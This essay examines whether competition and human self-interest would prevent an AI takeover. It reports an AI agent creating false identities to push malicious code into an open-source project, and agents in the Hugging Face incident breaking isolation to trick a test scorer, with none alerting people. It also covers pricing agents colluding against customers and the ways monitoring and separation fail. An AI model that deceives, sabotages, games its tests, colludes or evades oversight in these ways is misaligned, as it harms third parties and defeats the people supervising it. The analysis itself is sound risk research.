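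AI systems are already good at changing people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, supported the work.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a control group that chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

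| Human persuaders | Change they produced (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly as the debaters and keep its messages as short as theirs.

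Speed seems to matter because it lets an AI system make more claims. The system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. This is worrying for any safeguard that relies on people noticing when an AI system lies to them.

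The fourth experiment is closer to the question of whether people would hand something over, because it measured donations rather than changes of opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. But giving part of a £1 bonus to charity is very different from giving a stranger access to a factory. Someone with a fortune at stake would have far more reason to check the facts or ask a lawyer.

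Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation decision. This fading would be a problem for an AI system that needed loyal supporters for years, but not for one that needed a single payment or password, because a person who changed his mind the next day couldn't take it back.

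AISI has also seen an AI agent try to deceive people outside an experiment. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. The agent created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

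A student with no duty to guard the project helped stop the attack. According to Reuters, he had received more than 20 internship rejections and was looking for projects to improve his chances of a job when he noticed the sabotage and posted a warning. Two accounts run by the agent then contradicted him. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he began to doubt his conclusion, but checked it again and confirmed it.

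Ordinary self-interest therefore put a careful person in the right place, though largely by luck. The agent offered neither him nor the maintainer anything in return, so the incident is evidence about whether people resist deceit, but not about whether they resist bribes. The agent was also trying to complete its assigned test, not to take over, and the testers had allowed it onto the open internet with some safety filters switched off. Across 122 runs with several models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs and no evidence that they caused harm. However, it warns that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

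### People who use AI to seize power for themselves

Some owners and officials would want a powerful AI system because it could help them take what others have. A coup by a general using drones instead of soldiers could make an AI takeover more or less likely, though it would not itself be one.

A plot to seize power with AI could make an AI takeover more likely, because the plotters have to remove the safeguards that stand in their way. They want systems that obey them and not the law, so they have a reason to keep out inspectors who might have discovered that the systems were misaligned. They also cannot easily use people to control their AI systems, so a misaligned system might end up controlling weapons with almost nobody able to overrule it.

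A successful coup would also put many resources under one person's control. In the invented example with four resources, the chance that four separate guardians would all give in was 1 in 160,000. If one ruler held all four and had the same 5% chance of giving in, the system would have a 5% chance of getting everything. That is lower than the 17% for competing owners, so whether the coup made a takeover easier would depend on how divided control was beforehand.

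A secure ruler might block an AI takeover for the same reason the manager shuts down his system when he alone decides. He has a lot to lose, and no competitor at home can use the system if he rejects it, though a foreign rival might. He could forbid anyone to build more capable AI and enforce the ban with the powers he had seized. This would protect everyone else from an AI takeover, but they would already have lost control to him.

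If AI systems captured a country for a general and then followed his orders, that would be some evidence that they were obedient. But a misaligned system would also have good reason to follow his orders, at least until he had dismissed the last soldiers who could act against it.

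## Whether rival AI systems would keep one another in check

A misaligned system that escaped its owners' control could still meet resistance from other AI systems, because competing companies and governments build many of them for different purposes. If no system is strong enough to rule alone, one that tried to seize control would have to defeat its rivals as well as people, so it might do better by trading and obeying the law. This argument does not depend on AI systems being kind or even aligned, just as people can live fairly safely among selfish neighbours as long as work pays better than robbery.

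### Why AI systems might prefer trade to revolt

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that a takeover is a risky way to get what one wants and takes a lot of resources. He imagines an AI system about as capable as a person that wants only to produce paperclips. If it committed fraud, people might switch it off, and then it would produce none. If the law let it own property, it could earn money and buy paperclips openly.

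A much more capable system would have less to fear from the police, but Barnett thinks it would also have less reason to steal, just as a billionaire gains little by robbing someone on the minimum wage. It would also want the law to protect it from other AI systems. Barnett points out that societies do not seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would worry that theirs would be next. AI systems might have the same worry, since newer models would eventually make them obsolete.

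Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' list of counterarguments, makes a similar point about effort. Controlling the universe would in principle help her find romance, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. An AI system might find a takeover easier than she would, but a takeover would make sense only if it were easier than every ordinary way of reaching the system's goal. Many goals also have deadlines. A system that cares only about winning a timed chess game has no time to gather resources first.

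In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they care mostly about whether the locals respect their property, and much less about what the locals value. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings if the law that kept the peace among the robots also kept the peace between robots and people.

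In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler relies more on how people organize AI systems. He proposes dividing work among many AI services with limited tasks, which would struggle to collude because their abilities, knowledge and roles differ. For example, one service might write a program while another earns points for each fault it finds. To help hide a fault, the checker would have to give up points now for an uncertain benefit later, and a different checker might expose the fault anyway. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler repeats his claim that collusion "can readily be avoided", but applies it to systems that answer questions, not to agents that act on their own for days.

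### The comparison with corporations

Grace also tests the usual argument for an AI takeover by substituting corporations for AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power, and can do far more than any individual. The argument therefore implies that they are about to take control of the future. Corporations do cause real problems, but people and other organizations mostly keep those problems manageable.

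She expects critics to reply that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to take over. She argues that anyone who says this must show that AI systems are different.

Like a general who replaces his soldiers with drones, a company that replaced its staff with AI agents would no longer need the consent of people who might refuse to help it seize power. Corporations have sometimes taken political power. The English East India Company governed much of India with its own army until the British state took its place in 1858. Competition with French and Dutch companies did not protect the people it came to rule.

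### What the protection depends on

Rival AI systems would protect people from a takeover only under certain conditions:

- Their power is comparable, so none can defeat the rest.
- Their aims differ, so a revolt by one would be a loss for the others.
- They have no cheap way to make deals with one another that all of them can rely on.
- The laws that keep the peace among them also protect people.

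A student dissertation by Wu (2022), *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, concludes that several competing AI systems would probably be safer for people than a single dominant one. But Wu assumes much of what needs to be proved by defining competition as occurring between systems that have different goals and cannot destroy or control one another.

**Comparable power.** One developer could pull far ahead in capability even if its rivals were never more than a year behind. A one-year lead would make the leader's system about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals' if capability, on some measure, doubled every two years, and eight times as capable if it doubled every four months.

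Wu replies that stopping someone from dominating the world usually takes less time than dominating it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not gain control of the world, which is a good reason to doubt that every breakthrough would be decisive. However, the American government also chose not to use its bombs for conquest, and a misaligned system might choose differently.

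Thousands of agents may be copies of one model and so share the same aims. Suppose one of five AI systems plots a takeover, and each of the other four has a 50% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is about 6%. If they are copies that always react in the same way, the chance is 50%, however many copies there are.

AI models are better at keeping one another in check when they are developed separately, though they may still share flaws. Systems with different goals may also have some interests in common. For example, a system with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of winning at chess could both benefit from having more computers and from people no longer restricting what AI systems may do.

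Suppose two AI systems each hold 49% of the world's power, people hold the other 2%, and any alliance with more than half can defeat the remaining party. Either AI system could win with people's help, so both have a reason to offer people good terms. People are as useful an ally here as the other AI system, although they are far weaker. But if the two AI systems trust each other enough to make a deal, they don't need people.

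AI systems might be able to make such deals more easily than people can, for instance by inspecting each other's code. They might also fail to reach a deal, because neither could verify that the code it was shown was the code the other was running.

**Laws that protect people.** *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post about Hanson's view, begins by suggesting that, at first glance, a powerful creature would take a person's property if it was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus the value of anything the person might produce with it. Suppose a warehouse is worth $1 million to an AI system, and its human owner would use it to produce goods worth $100,000. The system gains by taking the warehouse unless theft would cost it more than $900,000. As people's work loses value, their safety depends more on the penalty for theft.

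Hanson recognizes that people might not be able to support themselves by working. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he notes that most horses could not earn even a subsistence wage. Unlike horses, people own land and shares, but this helps them only if AI systems continue to respect that ownership.

Barnett's example of people over 80 offers only a partial reason for AI systems to respect the law. Young people expect to become old, whereas an AI system can expect to become obsolete but not human. A law that protected obsolete AI systems and excluded people would serve it just as well. Similarly, at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory without the participation of any African government. The rules reduced the risk of war between the Europeans but did nothing to secure Africans' rights to their land.

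Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law makes conflict between people and AI systems more likely. In their models, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose giving AI systems some of the rights corporations have, including to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides have more to gain from peace.

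Greed could hinder this reform, because a company that keeps everything its AI system earns has a reason to oppose letting the system keep any of it. Property rights would also give AI systems a lawful way to build wealth, which could make a violent takeover less likely but a gradual loss of control more likely.

### Whether peace would leave people in control

Barnett draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war, because war destroys things they could have shared. But the settlement need not be good for the weaker side.

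Suppose people and a group of AI systems divide resources worth 100, and whoever wins a war gets them all. Neither side will accept less than it would expect to get from a war. The numbers in the table are invented.

| AI systems' chance of winning | Cost of war to AI systems | Cost of war to people | What people could keep in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 40 to 60 |
| 90% | 2 | 5 | 5 to 12 |
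| 99% | 0.1 | 1 | 0 to 1.1 |

Both sides gain from peace in every row, but in the last row people keep almost nothing. If AI made the economy very much larger, even 1% of it could leave everyone richer than today, and Barnett would object to calling that a catastrophe. The outcome could still be an AI takeover, because people who kept 1% under threat of war would probably no longer control what happened to them.

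A settlement also requires both sides to know there is a dispute. One of Barnett's critics gives the example of an AI system that could profit from secretly releasing a disease. AI systems do not fall ill, so it might take the risk if it thought it would probably escape detection. People would gladly pay it not to release the disease, but it could not ask for payment without revealing its plan. And if they did pay, another system could then make the same threat.

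Barnett replies that in the near future people could retaliate, and that later they would have too little influence to be worth attacking. His reply addresses deliberate attacks better than neglect, since people who clear forests destroy animals' homes without having anything against the animals. He answers that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements. They could, but judging by the table, they might get little from doing so.

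Rivalry could also lead to war between AI systems. Barnett himself worries about one fought with robot armies and new weapons. Such a war might kill a large part of humanity even if it prevented any one system from taking over. A balance of power is much safer for people if AI systems can block one another by exposing plots or refusing access to computers than if they have to fight.

### Price-setting agents that cooperate without an agreement

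AI agents can cooperate at other people's expense without making a deal. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, the agents saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. The researchers told the agents to maximize long-run profit, but did not suggest cooperating, gave them no way to exchange messages, and did not tell them that their competitor was also an AI system.

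In the main experiment's 42 runs with GPT-4, the agents typically charged more than firms would in ordinary competition. With one version of the instructions, which repeated that profit was the goal, the firms' combined profits came close to what a monopolist controlling both would have earned. The other version, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, led to lower prices, but they were still above the competitive level.

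The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Each wrote down plans for its next round, and some of these plans included warnings against starting one. To test whether the warnings mattered, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices for several rounds, and to a price rise by raising them.

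In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report similar results when firms use different pricing agents and when the agents run on the newer GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studies a different kind of market, where agents decided how much of several goods to sell, and finds that they divided the market between them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that such agents need no costly training for each new market, so firms could plausibly use them. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted generative AI pricing tools.

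These experiments partly support Barnett. The agents avoided a fight that would have cost both of them money, just as he expects AI systems to avoid war. But they did so at the expense of their customers, who had no part in the arrangement. The agents were also following their instructions, so the results are not evidence of misalignment.

Cooperating on a takeover would be harder, because cooperation on prices relies on repetition. Suppose two firms earn 10 each per round while both keep prices high. A firm that undercuts the other earns 18 once, and then both earn 4 per round in a price war. If the chance that another round follows is always d, keeping prices high pays better when

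10/(1 − d) > 18 + 4d/(1 − d),

which means that d must be above about 57%. With no next round, undercutting always wins. A system that reported its partners' plot could have them shut down before they could punish it, so the threat that keeps prices high might not keep plotters loyal. The experiments are better evidence that AI systems could settle into many small, repeated arrangements that harm people.

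### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI cooperated on a much larger scale when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

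OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board at its height.

METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The investigators used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It classified 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or passwords, which could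 be useful for almost any goal. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

The agents were therefore cheating on a test, and the evidence does not show that they wanted lasting control over people. But they did very little to stop one another. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. They found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which an agent did. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their job, or saw no easy way to do it.

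When one agent asked whether it should email a researcher for access to some data, another objected that this would be manipulating someone outside the test, and the first dropped the idea. But both kept working on the same unauthorized project.

The incident also weakens the hope that AI systems would be unable to rely on one another's promises. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others. One agreed, tried to delay, and apparently went ahead after another agent reminded it of its commitment. When agents began to confuse one another's identities, some adopted digital signatures. A signature proves who made a promise but doesn't force anyone to keep it, so the agents cooperated a good deal without binding contracts. But some ignored requests to wait or interfered with others' work.

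OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, which also matters for Drexler's proposal because separating AI systems can prevent collusion only while the separation holds. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning that might be the last.

There was so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. Its tendency to adopt the agents' point of view may also have made the cooperation look more impressive than it was.

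### What agents of rival firms would do

The incident does not settle how agents from competing firms would behave. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one OpenAI research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents also had similar tasks, and one could pass the test without making another fail.

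Agents of rival firms would often gain from each other's failures. An agent that buys parts for a car maker, for example, saves its owner money if it catches a supplier's agent lying. Owners might also reward their agents for exposing a competitor's dangerous product. Two different OpenAI models cooperated, which shows that cooperation can extend beyond copies of one model, but this is weak evidence about whether agents with different developers and opposing tasks would cooperate.

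However, agents with rival owners may not act as rivals themselves. The car maker's agent and the supplier's agent might both earn good scores by approving parts whose faults neither owner would discover until much later. In the pricing experiments, agents serving competing firms stopped undercutting each other because both earned more that way.

### Whether the market provides the right kind of competition

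AI systems could keep one another in check only if several developers of similar strength trained them independently. Owners would also have to assign some of the systems to watch the others, reward them for reporting problems, and make sure a person reads the reports. Two firms that sell similar models to the same customers may compete fiercely on price without meeting any of these conditions.

A market with a few similar models provides systems of comparable power, at least while no developer pulls far ahead, but it is much less likely to provide variety. Training a leading model costs so much that few firms can afford it, and each has good reason to copy methods that work for the others. Customers may also prefer one general agent that does a whole job to Drexler's many limited services.

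A greedy customer has little reason to pay for a monitor from a different AI developer. Suppose a bank can have its AI agents monitored by copies of the same model for free, or by another developer's model for $1 million a year. If the paid monitor would save the bank $200,000 a year in ordinary errors, the bank will choose the free one, even if the paid one would also reduce the risk of a takeover and that reduction would be worth $10 million to everyone else. A regulator could require monitoring by a separately developed model, but then the protection would come from the rule as well as from competition.

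When rival AI systems are comparably powerful, their developers are close together and have the most reason to hurry. The rivals would have to reduce a dangerous system's opportunity to take over by enough to offset the risk from that haste, and they might not if they share that system's flaws.

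## Handing over control piece by piece under competition

People could lose control by voluntarily handing decisions to AI systems, even if rival systems stopped one another from seizing power or none of them sought it. For example, a supplier might offer electric motors at a discount for ten minutes. A washing machine manufacturer whose AI system can place orders without approval would get the discount, while a competitor that needs a manager's signature would miss it and have to charge more. The faster company would gain customers, which would give its competitors a reason to stop requiring signatures too.

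### How one company hands over its decisions

A hypothetical washing machine maker earns $30 million a year, and its competitors can buy the same AI systems. It first lets an AI system pick which job applicants to interview. A personnel manager checks every choice for a year, then decides that checking one in fifty is enough. The company then lets the system buy steel and motors, at first with approval and later without, because the best offers last only minutes. Next, the system takes over planning shifts, setting budgets and deciding promotions, and the company dismisses 300 managers. The directors still vote on strategy, but the system writes the reports they read and suggests the options. The company usually does worse when they overrule the system, so they rarely do.

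Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to be cautious in this step-by-step way. Such caution keeps out systems that make visible mistakes, but every success also gives an organization a reason to hand over more control.

Each step raises the company's profit until its competitors copy the step and cut their prices. The company's profit then returns to $30 million a year, but it now needs the savings to earn that much. The table shows what would happen if the company put people back in charge of everything it had handed over, while its competitors did not.

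| Latest decision handed over | Yearly saving from this step | Yearly result if the company reversed every step so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | $2 million | $28 million profit |
| Purchasing | $8 million | $20 million profit |
| Management | $25 million | $5 million loss |
| Board decisions | $5 million | $10 million loss |

Once the firm hands over management, reversing that step becomes too costly. Taking back management alone would leave it a profit of $5 million a year, but if recruiting and training new managers cost $100 million, that would use up twenty years of profit. There might also be nobody to recruit, since Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon replace.

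A greedy monopolist would hand over the same decisions to save money. But with no competitors to force its prices down, it would keep the $35 million from the first three steps and earn $65 million a year. If it put people back in charge, its earnings would return to $30 million. Its owners would dislike that, but the company would survive. In this example, greed is enough to make a company give up control, but competition stops it from taking control back.

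A law requiring people to make these decisions at every company would remove most of the problem, because prices would rise at all of them, though the law would also have to cover imports. The company's loss of control therefore becomes part of an AI takeover only if governments can no longer pass or enforce such a law.

### The argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would also change what AI systems are like. Natural selection needs only three conditions, and none of them is specific to living things:

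- Variation: AI systems differ, for example in their goals or their ability to plan.
- Retention: new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers modify old models, reuse training data and imitate what worked.
- Unequal success: people copy or use some systems more than others.

Hendrycks points out that the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes in a population, makes no reference to genes. In its standard form it is

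change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors a system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much the successors differ from the original in that trait. Cov(w, z) is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The term with Δz covers changes between a system and its successors, such as when a developer retrains it.

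Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught breaking it. Agents with the looser instruction have more ways to make money. Suppose they start as 10% of all agents and leave 1.2 successors for every one left by a law-abiding agent. If retraining changes nothing, their share grows to 41% after ten generations and 81% after twenty. Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI systems could eventually pass within minutes.

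He concludes that selfish AI systems would spread. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. A company is more likely to switch off a system it could easily do without than one it relies on every day. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AI that they understand less well.

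This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. Hendrycks writes that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but a washing machine can also leave a laundry worker jobless.

Cooperation can evolve too. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with companions that have failed to feed. But Hendrycks argues that trading favours is worthwhile only while both sides have something to offer, and people might have little to offer a much more capable system. For the same reason, people rarely cooperate with ravens. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be far more closely related to one another than to people.

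Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since turned to systems that learn for themselves, which can do far more but are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up a safety feature for better performance, but not that the newer systems put their own spread first.

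### Whether buyers would breed obedience

The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, replies that Hendrycks confuses blind evolution with breeding. Dogs also vary, pass on their traits and differ in success, but people decide which dogs reproduce, and mostly choose friendly ones. Developers, customers and regulators likewise decide which AI systems survive, and they want systems that cooperate. In the paper the essay is based on, *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that even a ruthless market need not favour selfishness when intelligent people select the systems.

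Breeding for obedience works only if the breeders notice disobedience. In the example with the looser instruction, if people withdrew one in four of the offending agents in each generation before they left any successors, the offenders would leave 0.9 successors each on average instead of 1.2. Their share would fall from 10% to about 1% after twenty generations. If people caught fewer than one in six, the share would still grow. An agent with instructions not to get caught may be harder to identify than a dog that bites.

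Boudry also points to nuclear power, which became very safe although people had feared that competing operators would cut corners. He credits the technology itself and public fear of radiation, and he thinks regulation has gone too far. The example is good evidence that a frightened public can make an industry careful, but weaker evidence that customers can.

Boudry judges whether AI is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. People at OpenAI controlled the development of GPT-5, and GPT-4 did not produce it on its own. He agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could become dangerous if they competed and reproduced without human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to HUN-REN, a Hungarian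 research network, the three want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute. Boudry responds in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the dangerous scenario is further away than they suggest.

AI systems might pass from one scenario to the other without escaping anyone's control. For example, the washing-machine company's purchasing system could also buy the company's software. If it chose the next planning system by cost and delivery times, it would have no reason to pay extra for one that people could easily overrule. The company would still sign the contract, but nobody there would have compared the candidate systems.

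The owners could tell the purchasing system to prefer obedient software, and an obedient system would do so. Software could therefore still be bred for obedience after the system replaces human buyers. But if obedient software costs more, a company that insists on it will struggle against competitors that don't.

### Where wages, spending and votes stop mattering

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how whole industries might slip out of human control. In his story of a "production web", companies automate management to keep up with one another, and later replace nearly all their workers. They trade more and more among themselves until they need nothing from companies outside the web. They also sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they do harm. Even their directors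 cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch tells the story in three versions. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, governments demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies, and the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. All three versions end the same way because competition rewards faster production, whoever moves first. Critch compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one member wanders off. Correcting or shutting down a single AI system might therefore not be enough, and he also wants to reduce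 the competitive pressure. However, Critch wrote all three endings, so they illustrate his idea without testing it.

Critch assumes that the companies' AI systems end up with aims that do not match people's long-term interests. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each system may do just what its owner asks. They assume instead that AI becomes a better substitute for people in almost every role. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because they needed people, and the table shows how that could end.

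| Source of influence | Why it works now | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and strikes | About 60% of US output goes to pay for work, and employers need workers | AI does the work more cheaply |
| Spending | Consumer spending is about 70% of US output | People lose their wages, and AI systems make more of the economy's decisions |
| Taxes | Governments need productive citizens to tax | Most revenue comes from AI companies' profits |
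| Votes and protest | Governments need officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders | AI systems do those jobs |

A boycott that halved consumer spending today would remove about 35% of demand in the American economy. If consumers accounted for only 10% of the economy, the same boycott would remove 5%.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxes, so they can ignore their citizens more easily, but they still need people to staff their police and armies. In the production web, people keep some influence until the companies no longer need to appease them and can carry on without them.

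Wages might give little warning. In an illustrative projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task. A government could tax AI companies and pay everybody a generous income so they could keep spending. But people would then depend on the government for money while the government depended less on them.

### Whether people would let this happen

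Shareholders and voters would keep their legal powers for most of this process. The washing-machine company's shareholders could still replace the directors, and people would still legally own and control AI, as Andreessen says. But putting people back in charge would turn a $30 million profit into a loss, so greedy shareholders would vote against it.

Voters are in a better position because they can elect a government that binds every company at once. They keep this power as long as officials, police and soldiers carry out the law, or machines do so reliably. Legal control is therefore a good reason to doubt that automation must end in a loss of control, but it helps little if voters wait to use it until the government no longer needs them.

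People could also ask obedient AI systems for advice. The washing-machine company's system might truthfully tell the directors that their industry was losing the ability to manage itself, but it would also have to tell them that going back alone would bankrupt the company. The same advice would be more useful to a government, which could make all the companies change together.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account only ever makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies also organize and push back. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank, so they might oppose automation while they still have influence.

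This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider regulation and redistribution and argue that these can move the problem from one institution to another. But they say much less about organized opposition, and Jedlička is right that such opposition makes the outcome harder to predict. He does not claim that resistance would succeed, and he expects it could bring major social conflict. In one of Critch's versions, governments find no way to shut the companies down without a civil war.

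### How much work AI companies already delegate

AI companies have an especially strong reason to delegate, because faster research helps them build a better product before their competitors do. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared programs, in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't measure who decided what to build or who approved the result.

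In September 2026, Anthropic published a closer measure of control, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It reported that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

Both figures come from Anthropic, which profits if customers believe that Claude is good at such work. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

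METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It thought a survey about the use of Anthropic's models was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also objected that the report did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

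Anthropic also cites rapid progress on an outside benchmark, in which an AI system has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. But in its January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that success rates fell as tasks got longer, which limits how much a company can sensibly hand over.

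Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose writing code takes 60% of the time and reviewing it takes 40%, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast. The whole job then goes about 2.2 times as fast, and review takes up 87% of the time that remains. Speeding up the writing further would achieve very little, but halving the review time would make the whole job about 3.8 times as fast as it was originally. A company in a hurry therefore has most to gain from cutting human review of the AI's work. It could give the review to another AI system, if it trusted the two not to collude, or test each new model for longer before using it internally,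 but the extra testing would take time.

Anthropic says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. Claude is still domesticated by Boudry's test, because people decide which models to train and release. But if Claude leads a quarter of the research, it already influences what its successors will be like, even when people approve the results.

Anthropic would like the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, Scientific American reports. It also argues that a pause by one laboratory would only change who is in the lead, according to The Next Web. The washing-machine company has the same problem, because it would fall behind if it went back and its competitors did not.

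### What is left of the argument from selfishness

The argument that selfishness prevents a takeover assumes that people who hold wealth or office do not hand lasting control to AI systems. Nobody at the washing-machine company meant to hand over control. The shareholders kept their shares, the directors kept their seats, and each step made money for the company at the time. Selfish owners might prevent a coherent takeover by refusing every open demand for power, but people could still end up without control.

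Gradual delegation could also make a coherent takeover easier. A misaligned system that managed thousands of companies would already have access to their money and factories, and switching it off would halt production. In the earlier invented example of competition with strong mutual checks, the chance of takeover was 4%. If dependence on AI raised the chance of an opportunity from 20% to 30% and the chance of a failed response from 50% to 80%, the chance of takeover would rise to 9.6%.

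## Why a race can make every developer less careful

Developers may also skip precautions to win a race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculate how much safety competing teams would give up if each understood the danger and did what was best for itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that can race or pause, credits them with the first formal account of this race to the bottom.

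### How far teams cut safety

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

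Suppose a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.9, for a score of 0.6. A team with a capability of only 1.2 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.4, for a score of 0.8. The winner then has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

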